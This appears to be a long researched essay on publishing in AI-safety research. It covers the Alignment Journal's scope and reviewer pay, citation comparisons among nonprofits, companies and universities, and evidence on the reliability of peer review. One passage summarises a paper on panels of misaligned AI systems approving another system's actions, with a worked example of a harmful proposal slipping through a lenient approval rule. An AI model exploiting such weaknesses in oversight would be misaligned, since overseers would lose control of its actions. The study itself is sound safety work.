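In another accepted paper, Abram Demski proposed the definition of a "fair" decision problem that he had found missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent following a closely related theory would never prefer to rewrite itself. The philosopher Daniel Alexander Herrmann, who signed the reviewer abstract, thought the definition was perhaps the more significant contribution, but warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the framework suits Demski's favoured theory better than its rivals. Readers get these warnings with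 the paper, whereas they learned of Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory only because he posted them on his blog.

### What the Alignment Journal wants to publish

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. For now, it belongs to Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that also runs ILIAD. A fund for AI safety projects paid for the journal's first year.

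The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A submission might contain a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject benchmark papers, model evaluations that make no theoretical advance, and interpretability papers that only report findings from inside a network. MMLU and METR's time horizons would probably not qualify, but other venues already publish work of that kind.

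Papers don't have to be strictly new, and the editors would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea where the reason for the failure is clear. This comes close to the venue Soares found missing in 2018, when he wanted to publish work that had made its authors less confused. But each paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now.

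The ILIAD proceedings let authors publish their papers elsewhere later, but the Alignment Journal does not. The journal also requires authors to post a preprint. Its editors make exceptions for types of paper that arXiv, the usual server, doesn't allow, which should help authors whose surveys or position papers arXiv now excludes until after peer review.

### Reviewers' pay and the use of AI

The founders consider peer review a public good that is in short supply because reviewers gain little from doing it well. They proposed to start with the following payment:

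*q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early if they also wrote the abstract. The founders were willing to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and estimated that the research behind a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000.

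Many foreign students and government scientists, including those at the British AI Security Institute, cannot accept the payments. The founders also worried that reviewers would quarrel over what counts as excellent, and that outsiders would see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

The founders' main use for AI is finding reviewers. Standard software partly uses citations to identify researchers who work on related topics. It may miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different vocabularies and never cite each other, but a language model might detect it. A bad suggestion does little harm because an editor can ignore it. The founders also planned to have AI look for errors that an editor can easily check, and to give reviewers an AI-written report after they submit their own.

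There is some evidence for keeping people in charge of peer review. The AAAI conference gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that went through full review for its 2026 meeting. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But their most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, and theoretical alignment papers most need those judgements.

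### The journal in October 2026

The founders had hoped to start taking submissions in April at the earliest. They first invited selected authors to submit, then opened the journal to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. At the time, the journal's website listed eight senior editors, seven advisers and four papers under review, but no published papers.

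| Paper under review | Subject | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" | When a panel of untrustworthy AI systems can safely approve another system's actions | 0 of 2 |
| "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" | When pursuing an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
| "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity" | Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings | 1 of 2 |
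| "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" | The limitations of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

The paper on delegation shows what kind of reviewer the journal needs. In it, an AI agent proposes actions, and each AI on a panel approves those that serve its own goals. Suppose the panel has two members, and a proposal is worth *u* to the human in charge, *u* + *x* to one member and *u* − *x* to the other, where a safe default is worth zero. Neither member shares the human's goals, but *u* is the average of their two values. If both approve, both values are positive, so *u* is positive and the proposal is better for the human than the safe default.

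If the rule tolerates one disapproval, this protection disappears. With *u* = −1 and *x* = 3, the first member gains 2 and approves, and a harmful proposal passes. The paper proves more generally that a rule tolerating *k* disapprovals is safe exactly when the human's interests remain covered in this way after removing any *k* members. A reviewer has to check the algebra, know voting theory, and judge whether real AI systems could ever meet the condition, and few people can do all three.

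The journal had published nothing, so it had no turnaround times to report. In comments on the forum, Riedel said the goal was to publish papers about a month after submission, though not at first. The founders planned to give papers the permanent identifiers that libraries and databases use. Google Scholar should index the papers fairly easily, but more selective databases are harder to get into.

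### Whether the field needs its own venue

The founders' argument depends on three claims:

1. Researchers are producing good theoretical work on alignment.
2. Existing venues lack people who can review it.
3. A small new journal can find them.

Logical induction is good evidence that such work exists, and the ILIAD organisers received enough submissions to fill two issues. But the same people ran the conference, chose the papers and judged their quality. Herrmann's review of Demski's paper is more useful evidence, because it sets out what a specialist found valuable and what he doubted.

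The claim about existing venues is too strong. Specialist conferences published MIRI's proof software and a short version of logical induction, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of functional decision theory. The founders argue that reviewers at machine learning conferences are rushed and overvalue short-term gains in performance, and that those at traditional journals don't know the problems that motivate alignment research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers could find gaps in MIRI's proofs but often couldn't see the motivation for the theorems. This record better supports the narrower claim that authors can already get their mathematics checked, but seldom by someone who can also judge its importance for alignment.

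It is too early to tell whether the journal can find such people. Besides paying reviewers and using AI to search for them, the editors let researchers nominate themselves to review any paper listed on the website. This keeps one advantage of a forum, that the most interested readers respond, but an editor still decides who is qualified. By 22 October, just after the journal opened to everyone, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

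### Approval from within the community

A venue run by alignment researchers might certify work that outsiders would reject. When forum users experimented with reviewing one another's posts some years earlier, one commenter complained that much alignment work was conceptually confused but doubted that reviews would help. The commenter thought reviewers would have to think more clearly than the authors and would probably repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing.

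Other small fields face similar suspicions. In *When the Best Home for a Paper Is Not the Highest-Ranked Journal*, Ros Velasco (2026) described the *Journal of Boredom Studies*, which she co-founded in 2021. Major indexing databases have repeatedly objected that many of its authors belong to the society that publishes it. She replied that researchers in a small field naturally know one another and review one another's work, and that their communities become more diverse as they grow. This explains the overlap, but outsiders would see the same overlap in a field whose members shared a mistake.

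The Alignment Journal's founders want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and editors will typically invite at most one of the reviewers an author suggests. At least five of the eight senior editors hold university posts, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", and the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe. An adviser from outside the editorial team can hear complaints against editors. The website lists papers under review, so outsiders can work out which ones were never published and, from that, how often the editors reject papers.

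### Prestige and philosophy

The founders acknowledged that a new journal has no reputation and that an author who publishes there gives up the chance of a better-known venue. They hope that a respected board will help, and their advisers include Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. They also plan to give awards to the best papers, so that the journal can accept merely sound work and still attract excellent work. A young researcher looking for an academic job still has little reason to choose the journal over NeurIPS. Ros Velasco was still struggling with databases five years after founding her own journal.

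In a comment on the first announcement, a reader who thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that was unclear even to its author. Riedel replied that the journal could only review work in fields for which it had a good editor, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". But he saw no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of philosophy it should include.

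The published scope includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar joined the senior editors. The scope still excludes arguments that are unclear to their own authors, since nobody could show that they were wrong. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, reported that Lazar is also executive editor of another new venue for philosophers, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with its own conference. Lazar wrote that philosophers working on AI have often lacked a real community.

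### Why Distill stopped

The machine learning journal Distill had also tried to improve on ordinary papers by publishing articles with interactive diagrams. Its editors handled reviews on GitHub and made them public when an article appeared. They were content to keep the journal small, because its purpose was to make unusual forms of research respectable (Distill, 2018). They knew many of their authors and often had to bring in independent editors to avoid conflicts of interest.

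In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus. The editors had become less certain that they should run a journal rather than encourage authors to self-publish. Running the journal created a lot of friction, distracted them from the parts of publishing they cared about, and had left the volunteer team struggling with burnout. Distill now describes the hiatus as indefinite and accepts no submissions.

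The ILIAD organisers had studied Distill's reasons for stopping, and the Alignment Journal's founders avoided some of the same burdens. They don't plan to support interactive articles, and were willing to start with plain PDFs. They have a software lead and a head of operations, and have promised to keep accepted papers online even if the journal closes. They pay reviewers, but not the editors who handle papers. Distill's editors burned out, and the ILIAD organisers found running the reviews more work than they could easily fit around their main jobs.

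## Citations of nonprofits, company labs and universities compared

About five years before co-founding the Alignment Journal, Jess Riedel helped build a database that let donors compare safety organisations, including several independent nonprofits, by their papers and citations. Later studies cover far more papers but mostly compare companies with universities, and nonprofits are hard to find in them. The results of all these studies depend partly on how they divide credit for joint work.

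### How to divide 300 citations

If a nonprofit, a university and a company write a paper together and 300 later works cite it, full counting gives each organisation 300 citations, for a combined total of 900. Fractional counting usually gives each 100. A variant divides the credit by author. If three of the six authors work at the nonprofit, two at the university and one at the company, the organisations get 150, 100 and 50 citations.

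Field-normalised counting divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of about the same age in the same field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, and the average article on AI of any kind had 16. Using these averages, the invented paper scores 300 ÷ 28 = 10.7 as a safety paper but 300 ÷ 16 = 18.8 as an AI paper.

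| Method | Nonprofit | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Fractional counting by organisation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fractional counting by author | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Field-normalised, as AI safety | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Field-normalised, as AI | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The last two rows give each organisation full credit. Dividing the credit equally would reduce the scores to 3.6 and 6.3.

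Normalising should help nonprofits that work on subjects few people write about. If the average paper on some branch of decision theory had 5 citations, a paper with 20 would score 4, the same as a safety paper with 112. But each paper has to be assigned to a field, and in a very small field one famous paper can raise the average and so lower every other paper's score. It is also hard to adjust for a paper's age. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social scientists, considered analysing citations as well as co-authorship but found no convincing way to make that adjustment in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints.

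### The 2020 database

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find everything that 17 organisations had written in a traditional academic format between 2016 and 2020, and found about 360 items. The organisations included independent nonprofits such as MIRI and Ought, university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and two AI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI did not exist yet.

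To qualify, an item had to be written for other researchers and motivated by a concern with making transformative AI safe. Riedel and Deibel left out anything that its authors would probably have written without that concern. They set a low bar for quality and did not require peer review. An organisation got credit if an author listed it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. All the organisations behind an item shared its citations equally, so a funder could receive as much credit as the researchers' employer.

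DeepMind, OpenAI and the two university centres contributed the most technical papers. Citations were so unequal that Riedel and Deibel added magnified charts to make the smaller totals readable. MIRI was at a particular disadvantage because it had stopped publishing most of its results. Its only papers dated 2020 had been available as preprints for several years. One of them, "Cheating Death in Damascus", had an unfair advantage over papers that first appeared in 2020 because people had been able to cite it since 2017.

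The database also shows how much a count can change when it includes forum posts:

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Total including blog and forum posts | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain why the number of papers fell, but suggested the pandemic, delays in finding recent work, and a move towards blog posts as possible reasons. The rise in the last row is consistent with a move towards blog posts, but they had collected posts haphazardly, and a post usually contains less research than a paper. They left posts out of their comparison of organisations.

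They also warned that the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "are massive". In their view, a citation count measures at best how much people discuss a paper, and the most discussed papers are no more likely to be the most important than the most discussed topics on Twitter are. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those about self-driving cars, could dominate the rankings because they had wider audiences.

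### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, thought the database favoured work connected with the listed organisations. He gave the example of two 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author. One introduced AugMix, a way of training image classifiers to cope with distorted pictures, and the other provided a standard test of how well classifiers handle blur, noise and similar damage. The database included only AugMix, although the other paper had four times as many citations and would have ranked first by a wide margin among that year's papers. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

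Riedel replied that the database was biased towards safety organisations of any size, because he could ask them for lists of their papers but had no efficient way to find researchers who worked elsewhere. He also considered Hendrycks's papers borderline, since he thought people would have done this research even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that, by that standard, about half of the DeepMind papers should be dropped too. Some of them built on work the database had left out, a paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter about proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of the DeepMind papers in question.

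Steinhardt then raised a problem with choosing papers by their authors' motives. He expected that if MIRI had worked on the same kind of proof, the database would have included its papers even if academics had taken little notice of them. Wong and Kolter's work did not qualify, though it was more useful because many other researchers had built on it. Riedel thought the hypothetical MIRI papers should not qualify either. He was open to including early papers that had started an important line of research, but said he lacked the expertise to recognise them.

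Steinhardt's objection is a strong one against using the database to compare nonprofits with universities. Excluding research with an obvious use outside AI safety also excludes much of the research that people outside AI safety cite. This probably lowered the figures for universities most, because ordinary university departments were not among the 17 organisations. The database is more useful for comparing MIRI with the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, because Riedel and Deibel searched for both organisations' work in the same way.

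### Five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly by searching the open index OpenAlex for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". They divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The table shows their figures for some of the institutions and for each group as a whole.

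| Institution | Papers | Citations | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| **All five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| **All six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

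The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Strauss and colleagues found that even after controlling for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

These figures cover all generative AI. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, using a broad definition that included policy research and studies of products already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than every university. OpenAI and Anthropic led because they had many citations per paper.

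A single missing paper can change such totals substantially. In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on using human ratings to train language models to follow instructions, the approach it later used for ChatGPT. The paper had 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, but the dataset apparently contained just an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including the missing paper would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, to 30,709, and its average per paper from 278 to about 470, but would hardly change its median.

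Indexes can also miss whole organisations. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected them from Anthropic's website. They also counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's blogs as papers, but had no comparable way of including Redwood Research's posts on the Alignment Forum.

The study did not include nonprofits as a group, and its method sometimes credits their work to universities. Each author counts towards only one institution, and the 11 companies and universities in the study take priority over other affiliations. On "Emergent Misalignment", for example, Owain Evans's one-eighth share of the citations would go to Berkeley rather than Truthful AI. The search terms would also exclude most of MIRI's mathematics and probably FAR.AI's attack on a Go program, regardless of where the authors worked.

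### ETO's figures

ETO uses a much larger collection and estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. It has published several sets of averages, in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, on the topic page ETO's *AI safety* and in ETO's later update:

| Years and source | Average safety article | Average AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022, *The state of global AI safety research* | 33 | 16 | 2.1 |
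| 2017–2022, topic page | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 2018–2023, *Still a drop in the bucket* | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |

The first two rows cover the same years, so they must differ because of the date of the count or changes to the data. The ratio varies less. In each case the average safety article was cited roughly twice as often as the average AI article, which counts against the idea that academics generally ignore safety research.

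ETO's data is much less informative about alignment nonprofits, because ETO defines safety research very broadly. *How we define AI safety tools* describes it as research on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Staff labelled articles using this definition, and ETO then trained a classifier to find others. The definition covers alignment, but also bias, explainability and resistance to corrupted data, which many academics study without any interest in whether AI could cause human extinction.

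The same definition leaves out some typical nonprofit work. It excludes research agendas and is less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research, as much of what Nate Soares called deconfusion does. MIRI's "Corrigibility" set out a problem and left it open, so it might not count as AI safety research, even though it introduced a term that safety researchers still use.

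ETO's lists of the ten leading organisations include no alignment nonprofit. The lists rank organisations by number of articles, and a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers could not be expected to match Carnegie Mellon's 675 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, the figure on ETO's topic page. Those articles averaged 91 citations each, compared with 156 for Google's 614. Google's lead is larger in the figures from Strauss and colleagues, where its papers averaged nearly four times as many citations as Carnegie Mellon's, but those figures cover all generative AI research.

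ETO also ranks organisations by how many of their articles are among the most cited 10% from each year. This method partly adjusts for age and prevents one very popular paper from deciding the result. First place still changed between editions, from Google for 2017–2022 to Carnegie Mellon for 2018–2023. ETO has since moved the period to 2019–2024 and reported more accurate data on authors' affiliations in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so some changes in rank may reflect better records rather than better research.

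### Comparing a nonprofit with a company

No study since 2020 appears to have directly compared the citations of independent nonprofits with those of company labs and universities. The conference paper tracker that ranked MATS first counted accepted papers, not citations. Nonprofits publish their own citation totals, but these are easy to misread. For example, the 17,000 citations that MATS reported in December 2026 look almost identical to OpenAI's 17,709.

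| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Average per paper | Credit for joint papers | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | More than 215 | More than 17,000 | About 79 | Full | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 | By author | March 2025 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 | By author | March 2025 |

This table cannot show which organisation has more influence. MATS's papers had up to 21 more months to collect citations, and they are largely safety research, while the other two rows cover generative AI as a whole. Splitting each paper's citations among its authors would also reduce MATS's total, perhaps by more than half, because fellows were a minority of authors on several of its best-known papers.

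Averages like those in the table can also be far from the citation count of a typical paper. David Manheim's three papers that began on forums had 57, 0 and 0 indexed citations in August 2022, an average of 19 and a median of 0. A nonprofit with one famous benchmark and twenty little-read reports would show the same pattern. A fair comparison would give medians for papers of the same age on similar subjects, but neither Strauss and colleagues nor ETO did this.

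Differences in size are easier to adjust for, at least for small groups. FAR.AI produced 13 papers in about its first 18 months and had 12 full-time staff by the end of that period, which comes to roughly 0.7 papers per person per year. The true rate was higher because the staff grew during that time, although university co-authors did some of the work. Calculating a similar figure for Google DeepMind would require knowing how many of its employees do research they are allowed to publish.

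Missing forum posts are harder to correct for because most collections start from papers that people already cite. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum post by Corm, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built this way. Corm began with about 350 papers, found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude select about 3,000 that were clearly about safety. Corm acknowledged that blog posts and work absent from arXiv were underrepresented. Redwood's posts on causal scrubbing could influence a line of research and still be missing from such a collection.

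Companies also have larger audiences. People who use ChatGPT or Claude in their research have a reason to cite the papers that explain how OpenAI and Anthropic trained them, and journalists and investors follow what these companies publish. Strauss and colleagues thought applied alignment research had helped make both companies' products prominent, but the products must also have brought readers to the research. Nonprofits seldom have products that draw attention to their papers, apart from benchmarks, datasets and open models.

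## What citation counts and referees' decisions measure

If companies collect more citations partly because they have larger audiences, a citation count is an imperfect guide to the value of research. The argument for using it as a guide anyway has three premises:

1. Valuable research changes what other researchers do.
2. Those researchers write papers.
3. In their papers, they cite the work that changed what they did.

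Valuable research gets cited, so uncited research probably has little value. But highly cited research isn't necessarily valuable, because authors may cite worthless work too.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible, since alignment research can hardly make AI safer if nobody acts differently because of it. But some changes in behavior are hard to see. For example, a researcher who reads that a method has failed may just choose another project.

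People outside universities who are influenced by research often don't write papers that cite it. An engineer who changes how a company tests its models after reading a nonprofit's report usually has no reason to publish anything. METR's time-horizon graph influenced forecasters and politicians, few of whom write papers that Google Scholar indexes.

The premise also fails when a subject has few researchers. The AI Safety Research Tracker lists 657 conference papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. A result cited by one in ten of the papers on its subject would get about 66 citations in interpretability and about 3 in agent foundations.

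Authors cite papers for many reasons. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) list several in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, including giving background, refuting a claim, and favouring friends or well-known scholars. Critics' citations count as much as anyone else's, so the fraudulent study that linked the MMR vaccine to autism is highly cited.

Citations can increase a paper's influence as well as record it. According to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, readers engage more seriously with papers that already have many citations. A good paper that starts with a small audience may therefore stay obscure.

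### How well citations match expert opinion

Nobody can observe the quality of research directly, which Vincent Traag (2025) calls the fundamental problem in evaluating research. The best available test of citation counts is to compare them with the opinions of experts who have read the work.

Thelwall and colleagues compared citation counts with expert grades for 87,739 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment in 2021. At least two experts had graded each article for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall and colleagues adjusted the citation counts for field and year, and used logarithms so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the averages.

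Articles with more citations tended to get better grades in all 34 subject areas, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, physics, biology and medicine, lowest in the arts and humanities, and 0.35 in mathematics. If quality and adjusted citations both follow a bell curve, the more cited of two random papers is also the better one about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.35, and about 70% of the time at 0.57. Every subject had at least one article among its 25 most cited that did not get the top grade.

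The true relationship could be weaker or stronger than these figures suggest. Eleven of the panels could look at citation data when their experts disagreed, which may have raised the correlations slightly. But each expert had to grade about 370 items in a year, and hasty grading would lower the correlations. The study also covers only journal articles that researchers had chosen as their best, so its results may not apply to preprints or conference papers.

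Citations match some aspects of quality better than others. Thelwall and colleagues, following a 2019 review by Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, hold that citations best reflect a paper's influence on science and may undervalue work whose strength is rigour, originality or benefit to society. In *Citation metrics covary with researchers’ assessments of the quality of their works*, researchers rated their own publications. Citations were related to every aspect of quality, most closely to scientific importance, but even that relationship was not very strong. This matters for alignment nonprofits, which hope above all to benefit society.

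### The NeurIPS experiments

Referees' decisions are the other common measure of research. NeurIPS has twice tested how much these decisions depend on luck by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, reexamined its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

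| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of acceptance by the other. Rejections were more consistent. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

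When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about these disagreements, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work with much the same result.

One rejection is therefore weak evidence against a paper. A paper with an even chance of acceptance at each conference has a one-in-eight chance of three rejections in a row. But luck can't explain a long series of rejections across an organisation's whole output, since ten papers with even chances would all be rejected only about once in a thousand times.

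Repeated rejections could still have a cause other than poor quality. Both NeurIPS committees came from the same pool of machine learning researchers. If nearly everyone in that pool undervalued agent foundations, both committees would reject a good paper on it, and this would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence gave a similar example, in which two committees accept whichever papers have the most references and so make consistent but wrong decisions. Cortes and Lawrence also saw some value in inconsistency, because it can keep referees from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

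### Reviewers' scores and later citations

To find out why the 2014 committees disagreed, Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the part of the score on which a paper's reviewers agree, *b* is how generous a reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing differences in generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

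Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

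This conclusion is reasonable, but it treats citations as the standard of quality. The accepted papers also all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, the unfamiliar notation that reviewers noticed in MIRI's early papers could have led to fewer readers as well as less favourable reviews.

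*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured influence differently, estimating from citation networks how far papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 had disrupted earlier lines of research. Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average score, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were among the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Referees may have had good reasons for rejecting the disruptive papers, since a paper can change the direction of research and still contain mistakes.

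### Reviewing at a larger scale

Submissions have grown greatly since these experiments. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied reviewers' first scores at ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. They simulated accepting the top 32% of papers by first score, then repeating the process with new reviewers. The second set of reviewers would accept 56% of the papers the first set accepted in 2023, but only 47% in 2027. The chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

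Reviewers of the same paper disagreed roughly as much as before, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the change up to 2025. But more papers had scores close to the cutoff, where small differences decide the outcome. Most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 came from using fewer reviews per paper and a scale with four levels instead of six.

These are simulations, and real decisions also depend on authors' replies and discussion among reviewers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used final scores from 2017 to 2025 and, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, found no significant trend. However, discussion may make scores look more reliable than they are. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

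### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers now let AI write their reviews. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which detection software had classed 21% as AI-generated. They then looked at 8,015 papers that had both AI and human reviews. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one at random, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human reviewers were better judges, because the people making the decisions may have ignored reviews that looked AI-generated.

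Baumann and colleagues also had AI systems review papers in a controlled test. The AI scores correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). When a language model rewrote the papers, the AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average, though the rewrites added no new scientific results. A rewritten paper's success with AI reviewers is therefore poor evidence that the original deserved to succeed.

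Using AI could make decisions depend less on luck. *APRES* (2026) found that language models can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees were. But if the same model reviewed every paper and undervalued conceptual work, researchers could no longer resubmit such work in the hope of a more sympathetic reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the report on the AAAI trial, gives some reason to worry, since the system had difficulty judging which of a paper's problems mattered most.

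### How often safety researchers agree

Specialist reviewers might notice what ordinary machine learning referees miss, but specialists also disagree about which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge research proposals.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it individually, then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

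| Judgements compared | Agreement on which proposal was better |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final benchmark | 77% (estimate) |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, though it seems to have helped researchers who ended up confident. The 77% figure applies to fairly easy cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best AI model they tested agreed with that researcher 60% of the time.

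The recorded discussions help explain the low agreement. In 23% of cases, researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, since they had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion. Finished papers may also be easier to judge than proposals because they contain results. Even so, *TASTE* gives a reason to doubt that referees' decisions would be much more consistent at a specialist venue. Their decisions might still be better if they avoided mistakes that outsiders tend to share.

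### Alternatives to citations and referees

People who distrust citations and conference decisions can look for other evidence that research is valuable, but each kind of evidence is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use by AI companies and governments | Influence on people who don't write papers | Confidential use, and ideas that nobody can apply yet |
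| Funders' expert reviews | The quality of unpublished work and plans | The opinions of experts the funder didn't ask |
| LessWrong's annual review | Posts that readers still value after a year | Mistakes that most readers of the forum share |
| Replication | Whether a result holds up | Whether the result matters |
| Benchmark tests | Whether a method reduces a particular failure | Failures that the benchmark doesn't cover |

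The most direct evidence that research has influence is that people use it. KataGo's developers changed how they trained their program because of FAR.AI's attack, so the attack influenced them regardless of how many papers cite it. But companies also adopt research because it helps them sell products, as when they advertise their MMLU scores. Theoretical work may have no users until someone builds the kind of system it describes.

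A funder can pay experts to spend far more time on a piece of work than a conference referee would, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016. The result depends on which experts the funder chooses, and outsiders usually can't check it.

In LessWrong's review, users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year. By then they know whether an idea has been useful to them, which a referee can only guess. The review also covers work that citation indexes leave out, but the voters belong to the same community as the authors.

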